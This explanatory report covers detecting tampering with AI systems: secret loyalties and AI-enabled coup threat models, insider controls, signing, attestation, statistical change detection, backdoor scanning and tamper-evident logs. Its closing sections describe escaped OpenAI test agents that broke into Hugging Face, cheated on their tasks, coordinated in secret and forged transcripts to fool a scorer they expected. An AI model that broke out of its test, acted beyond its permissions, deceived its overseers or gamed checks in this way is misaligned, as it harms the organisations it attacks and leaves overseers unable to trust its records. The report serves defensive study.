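*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, raises the most serious worry about secret loyalties. A person who seizes power normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and they can refuse. If AI systems did most of that work, refusals would matter much less. A small group that controlled the training of those systems could make them loyal to itself, and every institution that used a copy would then be relying on a system that served the group. The systems might even pass the loyalty on to models they helped to build.

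The few people who control training probably still number in the dozens. Many engineers at a large vendor can see the data, code and test results, and a loyalty that needs tens of thousands of examples gives them a lot to notice. One insider working alone at three in the morning could change Grok's prompt, but retraining Grok unnoticed would be much harder. A chief executive who could pick the team and limit who saw its work would have a better chance. Automation may also reduce the number of witnesses. Banerjee and Aarne mention that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. If AI systems also review such code, a change to a training run might pass without a person reading it.

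The claim about copies is stronger. Vendors run the same weights for millions of users, and governments are among the customers. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. But most of those copies summarise documents and draft e-mails, and a disloyal model couldn't seize a parliament by doing that. The loyalty would have to reach systems that control weapons, communications or critical software, and a careful government would buy those from more than one vendor. Wide use also makes discovery more likely, because each additional user might stumble on the behaviour. A very narrow trigger would reduce that risk, but it would also make the model less useful to the plotters in situations they hadn't foreseen.

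The last step is the weakest at present because human refusal can still stop it. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots can't yet replace such a unit, but Davidson and colleagues consider a future in which they could. A plotter wouldn't have to replace everybody, since control of a few drone fleets and the army's communications might be enough to make resistance look hopeless. However, a government could train military systems to refuse plainly illegal orders. They might then be harder to use in a coup than frightened young conscripts, provided nobody had tampered with the training.

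A planted loyalty differs in practice from the hidden goals that researchers have worried for years an AI system might develop on its own, because a loyal model has a human accomplice. The accomplice can give it passwords, weaken the tests and explain away odd results. But the accomplice is also a weakness, because investigators can list the people with the motive and the access, while a goal that arose by accident has no author to look for. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* discusses the objection that a planted loyalty is just one more hidden goal and so adds little to the older concern.

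Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf across many situations. That may soon change, given that GPT-6 Astra deceived developers in AISI's tests, although only within a single task and not out of loyalty to anyone. Reliability would be a more immediate problem for plotters. Lamerton and Roger's models sometimes failed to show the loyalty even in conversations built to trigger it. When Lamerton and Roger trained models on more diluted data, an automated auditor that knew everything about the loyalty saw it in at most 3% of conversations.

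A would-be dictator might also manage without secrecy. A head of government who lawfully controls an army of obedient machines can give them orders, and a check for hidden loyalties would find nothing wrong. Davidson and colleagues treat open loyalty to a leader as a danger in its own right, and it seems the more likely route in a country whose courts and parliament are already weak. A coup through secretly loyal AI looks very unlikely in the next year or two. But armed forces keep equipment for decades, and it would be much cheaper to settle who may change these systems before buying them than afterwards.

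### Rules for people on the inside

Companies already have rules to stop one employee from stealing money, and most of them also apply to tampering with AI systems. With *separation of duties*, the person who writes a change can't also release it. With *two-person approval*, a second person has to agree before the change takes effect. At the warehouse, the administrator could propose a new speed limit for the robot, and the safety manager would have to accept it.

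A two-person approval rule must be enforced in software, and xAI's review process evidently wasn't. If the company's server had accepted only prompts digitally signed by two employees, a lone insider would have needed an accomplice or a stolen key. The second person also has to understand the change. A reviewer could easily judge an instruction to talk about South Africa, but would struggle with 60,000 training conversations or with two bland sentences about whom a model reports to. For training data, the second check should probably include an automatic scan of every example, run by a team that doesn't answer to the people who assembled the data.

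Approval takes time, which matters in an emergency. Few users would have wanted OpenAI to wait for a committee before it curbed ChatGPT's flattery. A reasonable compromise is to let one person stop a system or restore an earlier approved version, but require two people for anything new. An insider could still restore a version with a known flaw. A small operator, such as a warehouse with only one administrator, can't divide these duties among its staff. It could ask the vendor to confirm the most serious changes, although that gives the vendor more power over the robot.

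A *change log* records who altered what and when. It discourages people who expect to be caught, though it doesn't stop anybody, and xAI could use one to see whose account edited the prompt. The log is little use if the insider can edit it too, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, along with tight access controls and programmes to spot employees who may become a threat. These programmes can easily go too far, because a company that treats every unhappy engineer as a suspect will discourage the people most likely to report a problem.

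These rules work best against a person acting alone. They would not have protected Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's decision about the brakes was company policy and any second approver would presumably have signed off on it. They are also weak against a chief executive who can dismiss the reviewers. Some protection is possible if the rules apply to executives too, and if the board or an outside body holds one of the keys. Otherwise, protection depends on an employee speaking up.

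Five days before the Uber crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's testing operation, e-mailed executives and lawyers to warn that its cars were having far too many accidents and that some of the safety drivers were badly trained. Nobody acted on the warning in time. A law against retaliation wouldn't have changed that, since Miller was free to write the e-mail. He lacked somebody outside the chain of command with the power to stop the tests.

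Legal protection has improved since then. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires them to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. But the law mainly covers staff who assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who found a suspicious set of training conversations might not qualify, and might not be sure that an apparent loyalty was dangerous enough to count. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection since August 2026. Both laws help only if someone has seen something suspicious, which is less likely when fewer people take part in training a model.

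## How can an owner tell that a system was altered?

Few owners will get a warning from a whistleblower, so they need checks of their own. An owner who has the system's files can tell with near certainty whether anyone has changed them. An owner who rents a model on the vendor's servers sees only its answers and has to use statistics on them to infer a change. Both will find it much harder to tell whether the system was sound to begin with.

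### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short number calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight in a robot's model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The warehouse could calculate the hash of the robot's model on the day it finishes its safety tests, store the result somewhere safe and repeat the calculation every night. As long as the hashes match, the model file is the one the warehouse tested.

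A hash doesn't show who made the file. If the warehouse gets the hash from the vendor's download page, an attacker who controls that page can replace both the file and the hash. A *digital signature* solves this with a pair of keys. The vendor signs the file's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that someone used the private key to sign this exact file. The warehouse needs to get the public key only once, from a source it trusts, and can use it to check every later release.

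### Planning for a stolen key

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software updates, based on the assumption that someone will eventually steal a key. It calls for replacing stolen keys quickly, placing little trust in keys kept online, and requiring signatures from several keys.

TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The root role lists the valid keys for all the others, and its own keys can stay in a safe. The targets role signs the hashes of the update files. The snapshot role signs a list of the current records, so that an attacker can't combine parts of different releases. The timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the newest. A server has to use the timestamp key constantly, so that key stays online and is the easiest to steal, but a thief who has only that key can't approve new software.

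An attacker doesn't always need to forge an update. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker offers the robot a genuine, correctly signed older version with a flaw the vendor has since fixed. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps presenting an old version as the newest, so the robot never detects that a fix exists. Under The Update Framework (TUF), the robot stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. Every signed record also has an expiry date, so a robot that receives only old records will eventually detect the problem. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular renewals this requires "heartbeats" and considers them by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a narrow threat. The robot also needs a reliable clock, and a vendor that forgets to renew its records will leave its machines rejecting good updates. An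 early TUF specification acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and aims only to ensure that the blocking is noticed.

Rollback protection also stops an owner from returning to an older version when there is good reason to. OpenAI fixed its flattering model by restoring the previous one, and a warehouse might want to do the same after a bad robot update. The vendor can allow this by re-releasing the old software under a higher version number, but then the owner needs the vendor's consent.

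Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two stores of signed records. One lists every approved file, and its keys can stay offline. The other is online and selects the files for each car. The car's main computer accepts a file only if both sets of records agree, so an attacker who takes over the online store can choose among approved files but can't add a malicious one. Uptane allows computers that are very slow or have little memory to make only a partial check, so they are less protected. The project says several major carmakers have adopted the design, but it can name only a few users because the industry is so secretive. A car buyer therefore has little chance of finding out whether a given model uses it.

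The benefit of several keys is easy to calculate. Suppose that a release needs signatures from three of five keys, and that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, an attacker obtains at least three with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. With a single key, the chance would be 5%, more than forty times as high.

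The weak assumption here is that each key is stolen independently. The five keyholders may work in the same office, use the same brand of security device, open the same fraudulent e-mail and answer to the same manager. A 1% chance each year of a single break-in that exposes all five keys would raise the total to about 1.1%, nearly ten times the original figure. Unnoticed thefts also accumulate. If the vendor never replaced its keys, each would have a 40% chance of being stolen within ten years, and the chance that a thief had at least three would be about 32%. To get the full benefit, a vendor has to spread its keys across different people, places and devices, and replace them regularly.

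### Signed models, attested machines and public logs

An AI model can consist of dozens of large files. Signing tools list every file's hash in a manifest and sign the manifest, so that nobody can swap one file unnoticed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announces a free tool that does this for models of any format and size. Google (2025), which developed the tool with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, says it lets users verify that an application is using exactly the model its developers created.

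NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. NVIDIA's software for running these models automatically checks the hashes of downloaded files, but customers have to install a separate tool to check the signature, and some busy customers will presumably never do so.

An intruder who controls the robot's operating system could also make a check that runs on the robot report the correct hash while the robot runs a different model. *Remote attestation* addresses this with a protected chip. When the robot starts, each piece of software calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and the chip stores the results. The owner then sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The owner compares the hashes with those of approved software. Because the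 number is new each time, an intruder can't replay an old answer.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to a server that has attested to running software Apple has published in a public log. This is meant to protect customers even from Apple's own staff. However, attestation is reliable only if the server's chip is secure. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. The attack required physical access to the server, which the company hosting it has, so this requirement doesn't protect a customer who suspects that company.

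A public log of released software makes it harder to send one customer a special version. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how one signing method records signatures in Rekor, a log that anyone can search. The log's structure exposes any attempt to remove or alter an old entry. If the robots refuse software that isn't in the log, a vendor forced by a government to tamper with one customer's machines would have to leave public evidence. A vendor can also watch the log for signatures that it didn't make, which would reveal a stolen key. But somebody has to check the log to notice these signs, and an entry shows only that a release exists.

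A correctly signed model may still be harmful. If an insider poisoned the training data, the vendor would sign the poisoned weights, the log would list them and attestation would confirm that the robot was running them. If Newag did write the locks that researchers found in its trains, its signature on that software would have been genuine. These methods also miss agent hijacking, which changes no software. The warehouse can hash its system prompt and safety settings along with the model, which takes very little computation and would reveal a secret edit. Hashing doesn't work for an agent's memory, which is supposed to change every day, so the owner needs event logs to see who changed it.

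### Testing a model that the owner can't inspect

A customer of a hosted model can check for changes only by sending prompts and comparing the answers with those from an earlier date or from a trusted copy, because it has no model file to hash. The answers normally vary even when nothing has changed, so the customer has to decide whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

An owner can compare a system's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent 25 prompts to a service and to a trusted copy, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text matched. They then calculated the distance between the two sets of answers as A + B − 2C, where A is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted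 copy, B is the same for the service, and C is the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. If both run the same model, C should be about as large as A and B, and the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

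In simulations with openly released models, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included hidden watermarks in the text and *quantisation*, storing the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that didn't match Meta's weights. Some of those services' answers were further off than a different model's would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the paper discloses this, and other companies' services passed too.

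Later methods are much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. These probabilities carry far more information than the chosen word, and the test could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 method. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The method also works only on services that return these probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach.

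Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They looked for short prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, even at the setting that should make it choose the most likely word every time. A tiny change to the weights makes one word more likely, and the other stops appearing. The researchers used up to five such prompts and sent each one three times. If both words remain equally likely, there is a 25% chance that only one appears in three tries, but only about a 0.1% chance that this happens on all five prompts. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes among 53 services. One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

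Such sensitive tests can't show why the answers changed. They may react to new server hardware, or to an accidental fault like those that affected Claude in 2025, as well as to a substituted model. That is fine for an early warning but dangerous as grounds for an accusation. Several studies from 2026 therefore try to separate fraud from honest differences:

- In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), researchers estimated how far a service's answers departed from those of the advertised model. A small change in the setting that controls randomness scored 0.04, while a different model scored 0.53.
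- *AgentProv* (2026) warns that tests based on text can falsely accuse a provider that merely adds its own system prompt. Its test looks at which tools an agent chooses, and it caught the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tried.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider. Even at that limit, an auditor who tested 100 honest providers could wrongly flag ten of them.

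A dishonest provider could also cheat on the test by recognising unusual test queries and sending only those to the advertised model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. A lone letter "x" arriving every hour would be easy to spot, so the warehouse would do better to mix its tests with real work and use prompts that look like ordinary invoices.

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 187 academic papers whose results relied on 17 such services. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the services, and 11 failed a test designed to identify the model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say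 that a failed test supports an accusation of fraud but doesn't prove it. The failure rate also can't be applied to Google or OpenAI, because it comes from resellers that hid where their models came from.

Vendors could remove much of the uncertainty by attesting which model they run, and researchers have evaluated hardware for that purpose. A vendor can also prove mathematically that an answer came from a given model, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. Both approaches require the vendor to cooperate, which a cheating vendor is the least likely to do.

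### How many prompts are enough?

Most owners care less about whether a model changed at all than about whether it got worse at their work. Suppose the warehouse's mail agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid invoices, and the owner wants to notice if the rate rises to 5%. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise (the power). The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

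n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 590 invoices. With that many, the owner would expect about 12 refusals from the old version and 30 from the new one. The invoices should all differ, because sending one invoice 590 times would measure only how the agent handles that invoice.

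Smaller changes take many more prompts to detect. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 prompts per version. If the vendor sent only one request in ten to a model that refuses 5%, the overall rate would be 2.3%, and detecting the difference would take roughly 37,000. An owner who ran the test every day would also get about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged model, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test before complaining to the vendor.

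### Why ordinary tests miss hidden triggers

Counting refusals works because they turn up in ordinary use, but a backdoor trained into a model may affect almost none of the prompts a tester would think of. If the trigger appears in one input per million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about three million random tests. The same arithmetic applies to any customer that tests a model before deployment, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

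The tester's chance may be even lower than one in a million. An attacker who picks four random words from a list of 10,000 can make 10¹⁶ possible phrases, so a tester is very unlikely to guess the right one by chance.

But a tester doesn't always need the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off several kinds of backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, and it also stopped refusing when a prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Backdoors like these are easier to find than the simple calculation suggests. But a careful attacker can narrow the trigger, as Lamerton and Roger did by training their disloyal models on thousands of near misses.

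### Searching the weights for a backdoor

An owner who has the weights can detect alterations more reliably than by guessing. The methods below gave the most informative results in 2026, but each worked only under certain conditions.

| Method | What the searcher needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones | Designed mainly for fixed trigger phrases; tested on models of up to 14 billion weights |
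| Trying a list of words (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights, the feared behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, and in the top three in 17 | Can't find a trigger that isn't on the list |
| Reading the weights directly (Khilar) | The weights of a further-trained model, without running it | Ranked a word from the trigger first in the whole vocabulary | Small models; an attacker can train against it |

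Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. It lets the model generate text, looks for recurring strings and tests whether they change the model's output and internal activity suspiciously. The results in the table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and apply to backdoors that always produce the same output. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

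The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Even a low rate matters because most scanned models will presumably be clean. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

The scanner's assumption can also fail. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, then let the model generate 512 texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A theme can be expressed in many ways, so there is no single string for the model to repeat.

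Hughes and colleagues gave the searcher more help by assuming that it knew which behaviour to fear, such as answering harmful questions. They built about 800 backdoored models with between one billion and 70 billion weights. Their most successful method tried some 24,000 words or pieces of words, one at a time, on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the feared behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million test prompts for each model. The researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, so the test shows only that the method can recognise a trigger already on its list. If the trigger could be any two items on the list, a searcher would have to try 576 million combinations. More sophisticated methods, which used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, never found the planted one.

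Some of the backdoors Hughes and colleagues tested had no trigger word. One made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and someone searching through a list of odd words wouldn't find it unless they already suspected that Musk was the target. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on the model recognising its situation even more dangerous, but they didn't test any.

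Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, detects triggers without test prompts by looking for the mark that a trigger leaves in the weights during further training. Khilar fixed the detection rule before building some of the test triggers, which makes it less likely that the method only fits the examples. But in eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, the method no longer ranked the trigger first overall, although it still ranked it first in at least one of the places examined. Combining the results from those places better might catch such models, until attackers adapted again.

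A positive result needs careful reading too. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, 97% of randomly chosen words made a safety classifier call harmful requests safe, so the real trigger was hard to pick out. Checking how each word affected the model's internal workings removed most of these false positives. For a warehouse, though, it may matter little whether somebody planted the weakness or it came from careless training, because the warehouse shouldn't rely on a safety filter that almost any word can switch off.

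## Who keeps the records, and what do auditors see?

A hash can show that a robot's software changed overnight, but not who changed it. To find that out, the owner needs an *event log*, a record the system writes as things happen. Whoever holds the log has a lot of power in a later dispute, which is a problem if the holder is also a suspect.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose the warehouse robot drives into a worker. An investigator would need to know the robot's software version, model hash, settings and system prompt at that moment. For every change, the log should keep both the old value and the new one.

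The log must also include the robot's inputs, such as job orders, camera images and messages, because without them a hijacking looks like a malfunction. The robot's actions are the commands it sent to its motors or, for a software agent, its tool requests and their results.

Identity is usually the hardest thing to record. The log should tie each change to one person or program, and to whoever approved it. A shared password like Yarbo's makes that impossible. An agent that works with a clerk's credentials causes a similar problem, because the payment system records the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent sent the money.

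Clocks have to agree too. If the robot logs the collision on a clock that is five minutes slow, and another system logs a speed change on a correct clock, a change made two minutes before the collision will appear to have come three minutes after it.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, recommends keeping an agent's permissions, prompts, system instructions, tool use, approvals and security alerts, and notes that these records may show what a company intended and which risks it knew about. That is good advice for a careful company, but the prospect of such evidence gives a careless one a reason to keep less, although the law requires some logs regardless. Keeping everything would also intrude on staff privacy, since a robot's camera films them all day. A sensible compromise would be to overwrite images after a few days unless there has been an accident,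 and to keep the record of changes for years, because it takes up very little space.

### How chained hashes expose an edit

A supervisor who raised the speed limit before the collision might want to change the log afterwards. In a chained log, each entry has a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Real logs use a hash such as SHA-256, but this example uses a much weaker rule that is easier to follow. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds a number that stands for the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

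| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, robot starts with software version 4.2 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 09:15, supervisor sets the speed limit to 1.8 metres per second | 18, later edited to 12 | 12 | 06 |
| 09:40, robot hits a worker | 40 | 24 | 82 |
| 09:52, supervisor switches the robot off | 52 | 20 | 26 |

The second code is 12 because 7 × 42 + 18 = 312. If the supervisor edits that entry to show a limit of 1.2, its code becomes 06 and both later codes change. The supervisor could recalculate the whole chain to look consistent, but it would end in 26. If the robot had already sent the original final code, 20, to the warehouse's insurer, the insurer could see that somebody had edited the log. If the robot sent a code only once an hour, the supervisor would have up to an hour to make an edit that nobody could detect.

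Now suppose the supervisor had raised the limit through a maintenance port that writes nothing to the log. The log would contain three entries, with the codes 42, 34 and 90. The insurer would receive 90, and every check would pass. Chaining protects the entries a system writes, including any false ones, but it can't reveal an event the system never recorded. Another record might reveal it. If wheel sensors showed the robot moving at 1.8 metres per second under a recorded limit of 1.2, an investigator would know to look for an unrecorded change.

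### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

An accurate record is of little use to people who can't get it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing near the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

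The two sides disagreed about a "collision snapshot", a file of video and sensor data from the moments around the impact. The car had sent it to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla maintained for years that it didn't have the data. According to the Washington Post's account in August 2025, experts for the plaintiffs copied the memory of the wrecked car's Autopilot computer, and a hacker known as greentheonly found the snapshot there. It was still recoverable because deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The memory also showed that the car had sent the file to Tesla, which then found its own copy. Tesla said it had been clumsy and had not hidden anything.

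The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead but had not warned McGee. Tesla blamed McGee alone because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Early in 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

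Tesla, the company the plaintiffs were suing, had the only readable copy of this car's record. A chained log would have made no difference, because nobody had tampered with the car or edited the record. A court can order a company to hand over a record, but that doesn't help if the company believes or claims it has no such record. This problem could be avoided if cars and robots sent the owner a copy whenever they sent one to the vendor. Even a receipt with the file's hash and upload time would have made it much harder for Tesla to overlook the snapshot.

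### Can an affected outsider challenge what an agent did?

Angulo at least knew which car had hit him, but someone whose flight booking disappears may not know that an agent cancelled it, let alone whose agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined how well 63 public documents about AI agents cover this problem. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

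The items described what agents do much more clearly than how anyone can object. The agent's tools were clear in 40 items and its activity records in 37. Six made clear when somebody could step in before a consequential act, and two explained how to repair the damage afterwards. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an act and obtain a review, and it was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, not a description of an actual agent.

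These counts cover documents, so they don't show how many agents in use lack a complaints process. A company may have one that it never wrote about, and a paper about an agent's programming skills has little reason to mention complaints. Shi and DiFranzo picked items with plenty of technical detail, and one person classified them. Another 28 items partly described a route for challenges. Still, 30 items clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, the people who might need to complain.

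Shi and DiFranzo argue that different people need different views of the same record. A developer needs the full sequence of actions, while an affected outsider may need only the act that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation's name and a way to get the act corrected. Suppose the warehouse's mail agent wrongly rejects a supplier's invoice. The rejection could include a reference number and the address of a person who can reopen the case. The supplier wouldn't see the system prompt or other suppliers' mail, and couldn't tell whether someone had tampered with the agent, but the warehouse could use the number to find the entry in the full log.

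### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a large technology company, couldn't at first tell whose AI agents had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend in July 2026. The company runs a site where developers publish AI models and datasets for others to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that it had recovered a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI later identified the agents as its own. They had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

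Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. An investigator who depends on a vendor's hosted model could be blocked in the same way, and would also have to send the vendor the evidence.

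Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, and it verified its published software as clean. A poisoned model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it, so this finding matters to far more people than the break-in itself. But the agents got further than the first notice suggested. Axios reports that they could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of a longer timeline that the company published on 27 July, adds that the agents reached a small number of code repositories and gained both read and write access, though Hugging Face still found no unauthorised change in any software it had released.

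The agents therefore appear to have altered no hosted model, although they may have had the means to alter some of the company's code. This conclusion comes mostly from Hugging Face itself, which was working with outside forensic specialists. Developers who signed their models before the breach can independently check the hosted copies against their signatures.

### What METR was allowed to examine

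OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

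OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from the last week. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI requested the seventh, which asked whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into any system, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR therefore can't confirm Hugging Face's finding that its models were untouched.

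The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also couldn't query the research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This ruled out reruns like those Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that any cuts important to its conclusions are marked in the text. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR worked under even tighter terms when it evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, because the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post.

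At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the researchers' third visit, it added a set of 1,196, which covered nearly all the agents that had communicated with one another. The researchers learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would presumably have published that mistake.

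### What METR found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They worked out within hours how to get the right answers by cheating. OpenAI had never set up an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but the agents believed it had. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this supposed scorer worked.

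The agents tried to falsify their records because they expected a scorer to read them. Some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but apparently printed "SPOOFTEST". METR concedes that it might have missed more careful forgeries. A chained log wouldn't have helped either, since it would have protected the false command too.

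METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries. But by 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held their messages, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day, so METR can't rule out that some had been changed. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This check, like comparing a speed setting with the wheel sensors, works only when two records cover the same events.

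The three reviewers had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for them to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, because it tended to adopt the rogue agents' reasoning. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with an innocent description. METR noticed no deliberate lies by the model but isn't confident that it would have caught one. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

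Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the newspaper that the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI covered the full two months in a separate, less detailed report. OpenAI reported there that one of its teams saw models reaching the internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

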